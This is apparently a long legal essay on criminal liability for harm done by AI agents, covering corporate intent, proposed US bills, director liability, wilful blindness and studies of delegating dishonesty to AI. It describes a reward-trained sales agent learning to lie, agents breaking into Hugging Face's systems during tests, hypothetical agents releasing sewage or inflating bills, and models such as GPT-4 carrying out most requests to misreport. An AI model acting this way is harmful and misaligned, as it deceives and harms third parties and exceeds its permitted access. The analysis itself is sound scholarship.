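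The theory extends to knowledge, because a company must know whatever facts its system needs to work. A bank that marks certain accounts as belonging to dead customers, and goes on charging them for financial advice, could know that those customers are dead even if no employee has ever looked at the list. Since the theory does not start from a person, it applies as easily to software as to a paper procedure.

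The High Court of Australia considered the theory in *Productivity Partners v ACCC* (2024). Productivity Partners ran Captain Cook College, which offered online courses that students paid for with government loans. The college received its money if a student was still enrolled on a fixed date, and its recruiters had an incentive to sign up people who did not understand what they were agreeing to. As safeguards, the college had phoned new students and withdrawn those who never took part. It dropped both in 2015, when they were hurting its revenue.

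The High Court unanimously upheld a finding that the college had acted unconscionably. Justice Edelman drew on Bant's work to explain how a company's system can reveal its purposes. That endorsement is significant, but the case was civil, and unconscionable conduct does not require proof of an intention to harm anyone. The college's acting chief executive, Blake Wills, knew of the risk when the college removed the safeguards, and the court held him liable too. The judges did not have to decide whether a system could make a company guilty of a crime when every human in it was innocent.

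### What intent is for

Gervais and Nay, in *The Phantom Agent* (2026), argue that courts should ask whether treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional would serve the purpose of the particular rule, rather than whether an AI system can really intend something. In their view, legal intent serves different purposes in different areas of law. In contract law it separates binding promises from other talk, while in criminal law it sorts people by how much they are to blame. They would attribute the conduct to the people and companies behind AI systems, without making the systems legal persons.

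In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller insisted that he had been joking, because his words and behaviour had looked serious. US statutes similarly recognise contracts that software makes without human review, because the decision to use the software supplies the intent.

Judging intent by appearances works less well for crime. Contract law protected the buyer of the farm, who had relied on appearances. In a criminal trial, the requirement of intent protects the defendant, so appearances can help prove intent but should not replace it. Gervais and Nay reply that courts already infer intent from circumstances and convict companies, which have no minds. But courts usually infer a person's intent, and usually convict a company by attributing that person's intent to it. Gervais and Nay recognise the danger of sliding into strict liability,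 and for criminal law they favour limited use of recklessness and endangerment offences, which punish people for creating serious risks.

### A sales agent rewarded only for volume

Suppose an energy supplier trains an AI agent to sell contracts by telephone, and the agent's only reward is one point for each contract. Honest calls produce a contract 4% of the time, and calls with a false promise about prices do so 6% of the time. Over 10,000 calls, the agent would earn 400 points by being honest and 600 by lying, so the training favours lying even though nobody asked for it.

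The supplier could have deducted a point for each cancellation. If honestly treated customers never cancelled, lying would then score higher than honesty only if fewer than a third of the deceived customers cancelled. If half of them cancelled, lying would score 300 points and honesty would still score 400.

Bant's theory would support a strong case against a supplier that originally deducted cancellations but stopped because sales had fallen. Like the college, the supplier would have removed a safeguard to make more money. If it had never thought about cancellations, its system would show an intention to sell contracts, but hardly an intention to deceive.

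Under Gervais and Nay's approach, the result depends on the purpose of attributing the agent's conduct to the supplier. Treating the agent's promises as the supplier's would let a deceived customer hold the supplier to them, and the supplier would have little reason to object. To convict the supplier of a crime, they would instead consider whether it had deployed the agent recklessly.

Critics can object that both theories treat poor design as intent. Salespeople have always found dishonest ways to meet targets that managers chose badly. If the bad result proves that the company wanted it, the law would treat a careless company the same as a dishonest one.

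A defender of Bant's theory can answer that one bad result proves nothing, because liability depends on the system the company adopts and keeps. Companies normally correct the faults they find, so a company that sees its agent lying and leaves the reward unchanged has made lying part of how it does business.

The reply is persuasive if the company has seen the lies. But if a manager has read the complaints and kept the agent running, prosecutors may already have a guilty human. If another AI agent closed the complaints unread, the theory is harder to apply, and calling the result "intention" is harder to defend. The theory is most useful between these cases, such as when the sales team knows that half the customers cancel and the engineers know that cancellations do not affect the reward. Neither team knows enough to be guilty, but the company has chosen every part of the system. Even then,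 the evidence would support recklessness better than intention.

### An offence of failing to prevent harm by AI

Slabe avoids the search for intention by proposing a new offence, which he published in August 2026 and no legislature has adopted. The prosecution would have to prove two things:

- An AI system's conduct caused harm above a threshold set in the statute.
- The defendant developed and deployed that system, and using it internally would count as deploying it.

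The company would then be guilty unless it proved it had taken reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence to prevent such harm. Slabe borrows this structure from the UK's failure-to-prevent fraud offence, but drops the requirements for an associated person and a base offence. He describes the result as essentially a negligence offence in which the defendant has to prove it took care.

The offence would suit the Hugging Face intrusion much better than existing law. OpenAI had developed the agents and was using them internally. If the harm exceeded the threshold, the trial would be about OpenAI's precautions, including the missing filters, the warnings in May and June, and the repairs made before testing resumed. Slabe also points out that Hugging Face partnered with OpenAI instead of suing, which made commercial sense for a smaller company but meant that no civil court would examine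 those precautions at its request. A criminal court could also restrict a model or put the company on probation.

"Harm" needs a tighter definition, because an agent that wins a rival's customers by offering lower prices can lawfully do the rival enormous harm. Slabe counts it as an advantage that prosecutors would not have to fit an AI system's conduct to the elements of a crime, but a workable statute would have to list the harms it covers, such as death, damage to property or access to a computer without permission. Including unauthorized access would bring back an element of hacking, though without the hacker's state of mind.

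The proposal also applies only to companies that both develop and deploy a system. It would not cover the hospital that licensed its billing agent, even though the hospital set the target and kept the money. It might cover the developer, since releasing a system publicly counts as deployment, but the developer may know nothing about the hospital's target. A separate offence for companies that use AI systems would cover the hospital.

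In *Davies v Health and Safety Executive* (2002), the Court of Appeal accepted that workplace safety law could require an employer to prove its innocence, partly because the employer knows best what it could have done. An AI developer also knows best what it could have done, which supports placing a similar burden on it. But the more serious the conviction, the harder it is to justify convicting a company that the jury thinks may well have been careful.

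### Bills and laws about AI agents

US lawmakers have proposed several rules of their own, and California has enacted one.

| Measure | Who answers | Fault | Liability | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operators and developers of agents that hack | Recklessness, or perhaps negligence for developers | Criminal and civil | Bill, not law |
| GUARD Act | Companies that provide chatbots | Knowledge or recklessness about the risk, in the original bill | Includes criminal penalties | Bill, approved in a Senate committee |
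| CLAIM Act | Developers | None required | Civil | Draft bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Developers | Covers unintended actions | Apparently civil | Discussion draft |
| California's AB 316 | Developers, modifiers and users | Creates no new test | Civil | In force since 1 January 2026 |

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October in a news release that Targeted News Service carried. Graham (2026) reported in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it. The bill would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act.

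Accounts of the bill's fault elements differ. Roll Call describes liability for reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. According to a Taiwanese report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a developer would be liable if it lacked reasonable safeguards against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack. The difference matters because "should have known" is a negligence standard. A developer that never tested its agent for hacking skills might not be reckless, because nobody there was aware of the risk, but it could easily be negligent.

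For operators, 葉 describes a test of whether the operator knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage or loss. If the final text used that wording, courts would struggle to apply it, because software cannot be reckless. The test would also not cover an operator who only suspected that the agent would cause damage. Asking whether the operator was reckless in deploying the agent is a clearer test, because it concerns a human decision.

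On facts like those at Hugging Face, a prosecutor would no longer have to prove that anyone intended the break-in. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability, so it plainly knew they could hack, and the dispute would be about its safeguards. But to prove recklessness, the prosecutor would still have to show that a person was aware of the risk and connect that person to the company through respondeat superior. The bill also could not apply to what happened in July, because the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws.

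Leonard Bailey, the former Justice Department official who doubted that the existing Act applied, told Johnson that amending it might not help, since hacking laws are supposed to be technology neutral. The concern is reasonable, but Congress could address it by making it an offence to recklessly release any program that breaks into computers, whether an old-fashioned worm or an AI agent.

Senator Hawley's office says the GUARD Act would impose criminal penalties on companies whose chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or solicit them to harm themselves or others. Under the original bill, the U.S. Senate's *S. 3062* (2025), the fault lies in designing or offering a chatbot while knowing of such a risk or recklessly disregarding it. A prosecutor could therefore use pre-release test results as evidence and would not have to prove that anyone intended a particular conversation.

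Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for outsiders harmed by an AI system to sue its developer, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Stanciuc adds that a developer would be responsible for harm even if it had taken reasonable care. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the draft SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, and that most of its measures would start only after 18 months.

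California's AB 316 added section 1714.46 to the Civil Code. The section, which LASST cites in its suit against OpenAI, bars defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy. A defendant can still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and can argue that another person or company was at fault. The claimant must therefore still prove negligence where the claim requires it.

Copying AB 316 into criminal law would achieve little because the prosecution would still have to prove the required state of mind. Removing that requirement would mean creating a different offence.

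### Should care be a defence?

Under strict criminal liability, a company would be guilty of causing the harm however careful it had been. Paul Ohm encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers, though Roll Call does not report him asking for it in criminal law specifically. One argument for it is that the developer decides what to build, how to test it and when to release it, and holds nearly all the evidence. Another is that a prosecutor with a small budget may not be able to answer a large company's experts on what counts as reasonable care.

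Strict liability can also affect how much of an activity a company carries out, as the economist Steven Shavell showed in 1980 for accidents. Suppose that, even with every reasonable precaution, one test run in a million causes an intrusion that costs its victims $5 million. Each run then costs others $5 on average. A company with a due-diligence defence can ignore that cost and carry out a run worth only $3 to it, whereas a company that must pay for all the harm will not carry out that run.

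But damages would have the same effect without a conviction. Slabe is sympathetic to Weil's proposal to treat frontier AI development like keeping wild animals, so that developers would pay for harm however careful they had been, but he opposes the same rule in criminal law. The US Supreme Court has largely confined strict criminal liability to regulatory offences with modest penalties, and convicting a company that could prove it had done everything right would weaken the condemnation that a conviction is meant to express. It would also discourage useful work. Transporting nuclear waste has one narrow purpose, he argues, whereas AI has too many beneficial uses for lawmakers to assume that deterrence would do almost no harm.

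Strict criminal liability could also make incidents harder to discover. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and disclosed three intrusions that it had not noticed. If causing an intrusion were a crime however careful the company had been, each disclosure would have been close to a confession, and the company's lawyers might have advised against looking. A due-diligence defence gives a careful company something to gain from searching its records and reporting what it finds, though it does not remove the problem.

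The defence is worth keeping for serious harm, because even a careful company cannot guarantee that its agents will never cause it. A competent company can always file a report on time, so strict liability is easier to justify for narrow duties such as reporting an incident by a deadline or completing an audit before release, which Slabe also accepts.

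## Charging the individuals

If a court convicted OpenAI under Slabe's proposed offence, it could fine the company or put it on probation, but nobody who works there would get a criminal record. In June 2020 the California utility PG&E pleaded guilty to 84 counts of manslaughter after one of its power lines started a fire that destroyed the town of Paradise. Prosecutors did not charge any individual. According to *Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* (2025), the criminal fine was $3.5 million, and the chief executive who entered the plea had not worked for PG&E at the time of the fire.

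### Principals and accessories

The most direct route is to charge a person with the offence itself. A finance director who used the billing agent to commit fraud is a principal offender, the person who commits the crime. The prosecution must prove the whole fault element against the director personally, regardless of what it can prove about the hospital.

An accessory helps or encourages somebody else's crime, like a clerk who knowingly rewrites the agent's instructions for the dishonest director. In English law an accessory must intend to assist or encourage, and must know the facts that make the conduct criminal, even for strict liability offences. The Law Commission points out the odd result that a principal can be guilty despite having taken care, while somebody whose carelessness caused the offence is not guilty as an accessory.

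When an AI agent carries out a prohibited act without being told to, there may be no principal offender for anyone to assist or encourage. A manager who notices and says nothing has not encouraged a crime, because software cannot commit one. On the reasoning in *Miller*, the manager might still be liable as a principal for starting the agent and then letting it continue.

A director can also be an accessory to an offence that only a company can commit, but Parliament ruled this out for corporate manslaughter. If a hospital's AI agent gives a patient a fatal overdose and a court convicts the hospital of corporate manslaughter, the managers who skipped the safety tests cannot be accessories. Prosecutors would have to charge them with gross negligence manslaughter and overcome the argument that succeeded in *Rose*.

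### Consent, connivance and neglect

Many UK statutes make it easier to prosecute senior people. Under section 12 of the Fraud Act 2006, if a company commits fraud with the "consent or connivance" of a director, manager, secretary or similar officer, that officer is guilty of fraud too. Connivance means knowing about the conduct and deliberately ignoring it. The officer need not have helped anyone or known that the conduct was illegal. The Law Commission found the phrase "consent or connivance" in 1,456 pieces of legislation.

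The officer faces the same maximum sentence as any other offender, which for fraud is ten years in prison. A court can also ban the officer from acting as a company director for up to fifteen years.

These clauses cover fewer people than the senior-manager rule. In *R v Boal* (1992), the Court of Appeal held that a bookshop's deputy manager might not count as a "manager", because he may have run the shop from day to day without governing the company's affairs. The head of one important department could therefore make a company guilty under section 250 by committing an offence, but might not be liable under a consent or connivance clause for ignoring a colleague's offence.

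The clauses also apply only if the company is guilty. Suppose the finance director's instruction to "find another way" makes the hospital guilty of fraud through section 250, and the chief executive saw the instruction and chose not to interfere. The chief executive may then be guilty under section 12. If the agent had inflated the bills without any human committing fraud, the hospital would not be guilty, so section 12 would not apply to anyone.

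The Crown Prosecution Service told the Law Commission that the directing-mind test limited the use of consent and connivance clauses. Barnard's *Consent & connivance* (2024) described the clauses as established but rarely used, and suggested that they could soon be used more. Section 250 makes wider use more likely because it makes companies easier to convict.

Some statutes also make officers liable for company offences attributable to their neglect. The officer need not have known what was happening, as long as the circumstances should have prompted them to ask. Directors are probably most exposed to liability for an AI agent's unprompted conduct under these statutes, because the company's offence often doesn't require any person to be guilty.

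For example, a water company's AI agents might save electricity by releasing untreated sewage into a river. The company could be guilty of a strict liability pollution offence under the Environmental Permitting Regulations 2016. A director who was responsible for the agents and never asked how they had been tested could also be guilty and face up to five years in prison.

In *Huckerby v Elliott* (1970), the court accepted that a director may properly leave matters to another director or to a company official. Courts should hesitate to extend this to software, because an official is accountable for the work and can be expected to raise problems. A director who relies on an AI agent should therefore at least make sure that a person is supervising it.

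The Law Commission considers it unfair to convict someone on the basis of neglect when the offence requires more than negligence. Under the Specialist Printing Equipment and Materials (Offences) Act 2015, a careless director can be convicted of supplying equipment knowing that criminals will use it, even if only an employee knew. The Commission concluded that neglect should be enough only where the company's offence is one of negligence or strict liability. Without that limit, a director could be convicted of fraud just for failing to read a test report.

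### Corporate offences with no such clause

| Company's offence | What makes a senior officer guilty too |
|---|---|
| Fraud | Consent or connivance |
| Giving or taking bribes | Consent or connivance |
| Health and safety offences | Consent, connivance or neglect |
| Unauthorised access to a computer | No clause |
| Failing to prevent bribery, fraud or the facilitation of tax evasion | No clause |
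| Corporate manslaughter | No clause |

Section 14 of the *Bribery Act 2010*, the clause on officers' liability, covers the main bribery offences but not section 7, the failure-to-prevent offence. The 2017 tax provisions, *Corporate offences of failure to prevent facilitation of tax evasion*, and the fraud offence in section 199 have no such clause, and their only penalty is a fine. A board could refuse to pay for any fraud controls and make the company guilty without its members committing an offence.

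The Crown Prosecution Service suggested adding a consent or connivance clause to failure-to-prevent offences, and the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption wanted neglect to be enough. The Law Commission saw some logic in this, because these are in effect negligence offences, but it thought the link between a director's neglect and an employee's fraud was too remote. It also noted the anomaly that a neglectful director would be guilty if the company employed the fraudster, but not if the director employed the same person directly.

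Section 250 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has no clause making other officers liable, but it makes the company guilty of the same offence as the senior manager. If the statute that created that offence has such a clause, other officers should therefore be liable under it. Fraud legislation has one, but hacking legislation does not. If a head of testing makes the company guilty by letting its AI agents carry on inside another company's servers, no clause covers a chief executive who hears about it and stays silent. A prosecutor would probably have to prove that the chief executive intended the silence to encourage the head of testing.

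### The US responsible-corporate-officer doctrine

US federal law goes further for a small group of offences. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that repackaged manufacturers' drugs under its own label. A jury convicted him of shipping adulterated and misbranded drugs, although he had no personal part in the shipments. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that Congress had placed the burden on people who could at least find out about the danger, rather than on customers who could not. The majority declined to define which employees had a responsible share in a violation.

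John Park, the defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Park* (1975), was president of Acme Markets, a food chain with about 36,000 employees and 874 shops. Inspectors had found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse. Park raised this with the company's vice president for legal affairs, who said that the head of the Baltimore division was dealing with it. Inspectors still found rodents on their next visit. The jury convicted Park, and the judge fined him $250.

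The U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. The prosecution had to prove that his position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent or correct the violation, and that he failed to do so. It did not have to prove that he knew about the violation. An officer can avoid conviction by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation. The authorities had already warned Park about another Acme warehouse, and the Court considered this evidence that he could no longer justifiably rely on his system of delegation. An executive who hears that an AI agent has misbehaved twice would have similar trouble relying on an engineer's promise to fix it.

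Park paid a small fine, but the doctrine can also lead to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with about five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. From 2006, tests of the barns and hens repeatedly found salmonella. Before July 2010, the company tested its eggs only once, in 2009, and did not keep them off the market. An outbreak made an estimated 56,000 people ill, and officials traced it to the company's farms, where inspectors found manure piled to the rafters.

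Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours. They said they had not known that the eggs were contaminated when the company shipped them, and the trial judge found no evidence that they had. He still sentenced each to three months in prison and a $100,000 fine. The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the sentences in *United States v. DeCoster* (2016). Barnes & Thornburg's *Prison Sentence for Responsible Corporate Actors Upheld* gives the vote as two to one.

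The DeCosters argued that the court was sending them to prison for what other people had done. The Eighth Circuit replied that they were responsible for their own failure to fix conditions they had the power to change, and that the record showed negligence. The Cato Institute (2015) had warned in a brief that, if prison was permissible, every executive could reasonably fear imprisonment for acts outside their control. That warning is hard to reconcile with the powerlessness defence, and four years of positive tests made the DeCosters a poor example. The objection has more force against *Park*, which does not clearly require even negligence. The DeCosters later asked the Supreme Court to overrule *Park*, but the Court declined to hear the case.

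### Spoiled meat and stolen data

This doctrine covers few of the offences an AI agent might commit. Suppose a supermarket chain lets an agent control the refrigeration in its warehouses, and the agent saves electricity by letting the temperature rise at night. The meat spoils and the shops sell it. A prosecutor could charge the executive responsible for the warehouses under the food statute used against Park, without proving that anybody knew. Executives of a medical device company could face the same charge if its software made an infusion pump unsafe.

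The Clean Water Act and the Clean Air Act also mention responsible corporate officers, but prosecutors must still prove the negligence or knowledge that the particular offence requires. The responsible corporate officer doctrine does not cover fraud, antitrust or computer offences. An executive could therefore go to prison because an AI agent caused meat to spoil, but not solely because the agent broke into another company's servers.

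Congress could extend the doctrine to hacking by AI agents, but probably only with modest penalties. The Eighth Circuit accepted convictions without proof of knowledge partly because the offence was a misdemeanour punishable by at most one year in prison, and because the convictions would not gravely damage the DeCosters' reputations. A serious hacking conviction would be harder to defend on those grounds.

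### Naming somebody in advance

British financial regulators try to settle who is responsible before anything goes wrong. Under the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016 and now covers most financial firms, regulators must approve the people who hold the most senior posts, and each of them has a written statement of responsibilities. Firms must also make a named person responsible for certain risks. One example Law Commission consultees cited is the risk that criminals will use a bank for financial crime.

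If a firm breaks a regulatory rule, the regulator can penalise the manager responsible for that area for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent the breach. The regulator must prove the failure. The original plan would have made managers prove they had taken reasonable steps, but Parliament dropped that requirement in 2016. UK Finance told the Law Commission that new criminal offences for directors could bring that burden back.

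The case of Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of TSB, shows how the regime might work for AI. In 2018 the bank moved its customers' records to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many customers could not use their accounts. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, fined Abarca £81,620 because he had relied too readily on the supplier's assurances that it was prepared. A bank executive who accepts a vendor's word that an AI agent is safe could be fined on similar grounds, even if the agent does something nobody at the bank expected.

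The penalty is a fine or a ban from the industry, not a conviction. A separate criminal offence applies only to certain senior managers whose reckless decision causes a bank or similar institution to fail, and nobody appears to have been prosecuted for it. But the regime could be a useful model for AI developers. Under it, somebody would have known in advance that they were responsible for tests like OpenAI's, and could have insisted on the authority to stop them. A company might try to give the job to somebody junior and powerless, so regulators would need to approve the appointment, as they do at banks.

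### How often prosecutors charge anyone

In *The Corporate Criminal as Scapegoat* (2015), Brandon Garrett examined 306 agreements that let companies avoid conviction in US federal cases between 2001 and 2014. Prosecutors charged officers or employees in only 104 of the cases, about a third. That proportion may have changed since September 2015, when the Justice Department told companies that they would get no credit for cooperating unless they gave it the facts about the individuals involved. But even under that policy, prosecutors cannot convict an individual who lacked the fault that the offence requires.

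The British record is worse for prosecutors. In 2017 a Tesco subsidiary entered a deferred prosecution agreement over false accounting and agreed to pay a £129 million penalty. The Serious Fraud Office (SFO) charged three former executives. A judge found that two had no case to answer, the Court of Appeal agreed, and the SFO then offered no evidence against the third. In 2019 a Serco subsidiary agreed to pay £19.2 million over fraud in its electronic tagging contracts. The trial of two former executives collapsed in 2021 because the SFO had failed to disclose evidence properly, and both were acquitted. Juries also acquitted the individuals charged after the agreements with Sarclad and Güralp Systems.

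These cases failed for different reasons, and the Serco acquittals reveal little about the strength of the evidence. Together they show that a company's settlement is a poor guide to whether anybody is guilty, because an executive facing prison has a strong reason to contest what the company accepted.

### Individuals instead of companies?

*Free Will, Responsibility, and the Corporation* argues that the law should stop convicting companies and punish only the people who freely chose to cause the crime. Executives can take a bonus for cutting safety costs and leave shareholders and customers to pay the fine. Even a fine set in proportion to wealth deters a company less than it deters a person. A person worth $1 million who must pay $10,000 bears the whole cost, but if a company with $100 million pays $1 million, the manager who made the decision may lose almost nothing.

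The argument about incentives is a good reason to charge guilty executives, but not to let the company off. As the Supreme Court noted in 1909, punishing only individuals can leave the company with the profits. The proposal also fits its own example poorly, since the paper accepts that neither of the two PG&E chief executives it discusses chose to leave the faulty line unrepaired. It would work even less well when an AI agent commits a crime-like act that nobody chose, because abolishing corporate liability would then remove the only possible defendant.

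Prosecutors under pressure to charge a person might also choose whoever was nearest the machine. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control. The safety driver in the Uber crash pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver had been distracted, so the charge had some basis. But prosecutors did not charge the people at Uber who had decided to put one operator in each car instead of two, and to disable the car's own emergency braking while the computer was driving.

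The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes a different approach to self-driving cars. Once the relevant provisions are in force, the person in the driving seat will generally be immune from prosecution for how an authorised car drives itself, and the company behind the car will answer to a regulator for its safety.

Fault elements protect junior staff from the most serious charges. Suppose a hospital employee has to approve 600 of the AI agent's bills in an eight-hour shift, which leaves 48 seconds for each. An employee who misses a false bill at that speed is not dishonest, so a fraud charge should fail. Negligence offences are a greater danger, because a prosecutor can point to the employee's name on the approval and argue that a competent person would have noticed. Before charging the employee, a prosecutor should find out who set the quota and whether that person had been warned that 48 seconds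 was not enough.

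## Recognising and proving deliberate deniability

Whoever set the quota of 600 bills a shift may have misjudged how long it takes to check one. Or they may have wanted an employee's name on every approval, so that the employee would take the blame, while nobody really checked the bills. That would be engineered deniability. The quota looks the same on paper in either case, so a prosecutor has to prove why they chose it.

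### Five arrangements and their innocent explanations

Most ways of hiding what people know are also ordinary ways of running a business.

| Arrangement | Innocent explanation | Evidence against that explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent has a target but no limits | Finding its own route is what the agent is for, and nobody can list every unlawful one | A manager removed a limit because it reduced income |
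| Test reports do not reach the decision-maker | Senior people rely on summaries | Good results reached the decision-maker and bad ones did not |
| The company deletes logs after a few days | Storage costs money, and data protection law discourages keeping personal data | The company shortened the period after a complaint |
| An outside vendor runs the agent | The vendor has skills the company lacks | The company gave up its usual right to inspect a supplier's work |
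| Nobody reviews the outputs | Two teams each thought the other was doing it | Staff asked for a reviewer, and management refused although it could afford one |

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes features of AI that give a defendant a further explanation: an AI system can act in ways its developers did not foresee, and investigators may be able to find out what it did but not why. The paper uses the term "Hard AI Crimes" for cases in which no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. The term covers harm for which nobody was to blame, but also harm that investigators cannot practicably trace to the people who were to blame, who may have engineered deniability so that their crime would look like an accident.

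Having all five arrangements does not prove that a company planned them, because several can have the same innocent cause. A hospital that is short of money, for example, may buy a cheap agent from a vendor, keep few logs and have nobody to read them. If one honest company in four had each arrangement, and they occurred independently, only about one honest company in 1,000 would have all five. Shared causes make the combination more common than that. Inconsistency is better evidence of planning than the number of arrangements. A hospital that keeps its payroll logs for six years but its billing agent's logs for six days needs to explain the difference.

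### Choosing not to know

People avoided inconvenient knowledge before they could delegate to AI. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room*, asked participants to choose between taking $6 and leaving a stranger $1, or taking $5 and leaving the stranger $5. When participants could see both payments, 74% chose the equal split. In another version, the stranger's two payments might have been swapped, so that taking $6 would also be better for the stranger. Participants could find out for free by clicking a button, but about half did not. In the games where the payments had not been swapped, only 37% chose the equal split.

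Laziness may explain why some participants did not click. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, removed that explanation by making people open a folder whether or not they wanted to know. The proportion who chose the equal split still fell, from 78% to 22%. Their experiment had only 54 participants, half of whom made no decision about the money, so the exact percentages are unreliable. But *Ignorance by choice*, a meta-analysis of 6,531 participants by Vu, Soraperra and colleagues, found the same pattern. About 40% avoided information they could easily have obtained about how their choices affected others.

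People can also distance themselves from a decision by having someone else make it. In *Self-Interest through Delegation*, Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010) let participants either share money with a recipient themselves or hire an agent to do it. Recipients got significantly less when an agent decided, and often close to nothing. Participants who hired agents tended to pick those who gave away least, so they never had to ask anyone to be ungenerous.

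### Cheating through a machine

Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested whether machines have a similar effect. They ran 13 experiments in four main studies, with more than 8,000 participants in total. In the first study, 597 people in the United States each saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for every point reported. The rolls added up to 35, so falsely reporting ten sixes earned an extra 25 cents.

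Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple algorithm that reported for them. The results in the table are approximate. The last column, which Köbis and colleagues do not give, shows how many people they would have counted as honest if everyone had chosen at random.

| Method of reporting | Honest participants | Honest by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting each roll personally | 95% | Almost none |
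| Writing an explicit rule for each number | 75% | Almost none |
| Choosing one of three sets of training examples | 50% | 33% |
| Setting a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | 15% | 14% |

In a second study of 801 participants, 205 had to report the rolls themselves and 596 could choose whether to delegate. About half of the 596 delegated, and their honesty rates were almost the same as in the first study.

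The 15% figure has attracted the most attention, but it needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. A person who had no idea what the dial did would probably have counted as a cheat. Random choice cannot explain the whole result, however, because it would put only one in seven participants at the most dishonest setting. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of participants chose that setting.

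*Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation* (Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues, 2025) followed up the dial experiment with 788 participants. Those who were shown exactly what the algorithm would report at each setting tried more settings before deciding, but cheated just as much as the others. Changing the labels to "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating" raised the proportion choosing complete honesty from 11% to 30% and reduced the proportion choosing the most dishonest setting from 31% to 20%.

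This makes it less likely that people used the dial because they were unsure what it would do. Many seem to have been comfortable with cheating as long as nobody called it that. If managers are similar, giving a finance director a worrying test report may not change the director's decision, but the director will find it much harder to plead ignorance.

Companies usually instruct AI agents in words rather than with a dial. When Köbis and colleagues asked 390 people to write instructions for a die-roll task, about a quarter said they had asked for some cheating. That figure is closer to a company's position than the 85% who cheated with the dial. Independent readers classed 40% of the instructions as dishonest, which suggests that a jury might see a request to cheat where the writer would not admit to one. People asked humans to cheat about as often as they asked machines. The difference was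 also small in a separate game about declaring income for tax, where people wanted a human to declare 85% of their income on average and a machine to declare 83%.

The AI models complied with dishonest requests much more often than the humans did. In the die-roll game, human agents carried out 42% of the requests for complete dishonesty, even though they earned more for complying, while OpenAI's GPT-4 carried out 93%. In the tax game, the figures were 26% and 61%. Telling the models that dishonesty violates "principles of fairness and integrity" had little effect on three of the four tested in the die-roll game. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the end of the user's instruction worked best, but a user who wants to cheat has no reason to do that.

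All four models date from 2023 and 2024, so these rates may not apply to the agents companies use now. But using an obedient agent also deprives investigators of a witness, such as a clerk who refused to inflate a bill and may remember who asked.

### What a game about dice cannot show

No direct replication of the experiments by Köbis and colleagues appears to have come out in 2026. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a survey published in October 2026, discusses their findings alongside evidence that delegation sometimes makes people behave better. It cites *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, which found that using artificial agents encouraged cooperation among group members who had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. The effect of delegation probably depends on whether the person stands to gain by cheating,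 and an agent with a sales target is closer to the die-roll game used by Köbis and colleagues than to the shared-loss task.

Even so, nobody in that game could lose a job or go to prison. Each participant acted alone, for a few cents, with no colleagues who might object or boss who might demand results. A finance director has much more to gain and to lose, and the experiments cannot show which matters more. They make it plausible that some managers prefer vague targets because the targets are vague, but they do not help to prove that a particular manager did.

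### When refusing to look counts as knowing

Courts can sometimes treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. In *United States v. Jewell* (1976), a man in Tijuana tried to sell Charles Jewell marijuana, then offered him $100 to drive a car into the United States. Customs officers found 110 pounds of marijuana in a secret compartment. Jewell said he had noticed a space in the boot but had not known what was in it. A federal appeals court upheld his conviction for knowingly importing the drug, reasoning that a person who deliberately avoids the truth is as culpable as one who knows it.

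Anthony Kennedy, who later joined the Supreme Court, dissented. He thought the trial judge should have told the jury to convict Jewell only if he was aware of a high probability that the car contained drugs, and to acquit him if he actually believed it did not.

The Supreme Court adopted a test with a similar safeguard in *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011). Pentalpha, a Hong Kong company, had copied a deep fryer made by the French company SEB. It asked an American lawyer to check whether its product infringed any patents, but did not mention the copying, and the lawyer missed SEB's patent. The Court held that wilful blindness has two requirements:

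- The defendant must subjectively believe that there is a high probability that a fact exists.
- The defendant must take deliberate actions to avoid learning of that fact.

The Court took the test from criminal law to decide a civil patent case, and US criminal courts now use it. A hospital would be in Pentalpha's position if it hired an outside firm to test its billing agent but hid the receipts target from the firm because it suspected the target would make the agent cheat. A clean report from the firm would then be evidence against the hospital.

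The requirement of deliberate action matters when nobody reviews an agent's outputs. In *United States v. Giovannetti* (1990), a man had rented a house to illegal gamblers. Judge Posner, in a federal appeals court, said the trial judge should not have told the jury about wilful blindness, because the man had shown no curiosity but had done nothing to stop the truth from reaching him. A manager who never thinks of appointing a reviewer is in much the same position, but one who tells the reviewer to stop sending reports has acted to keep the truth away.

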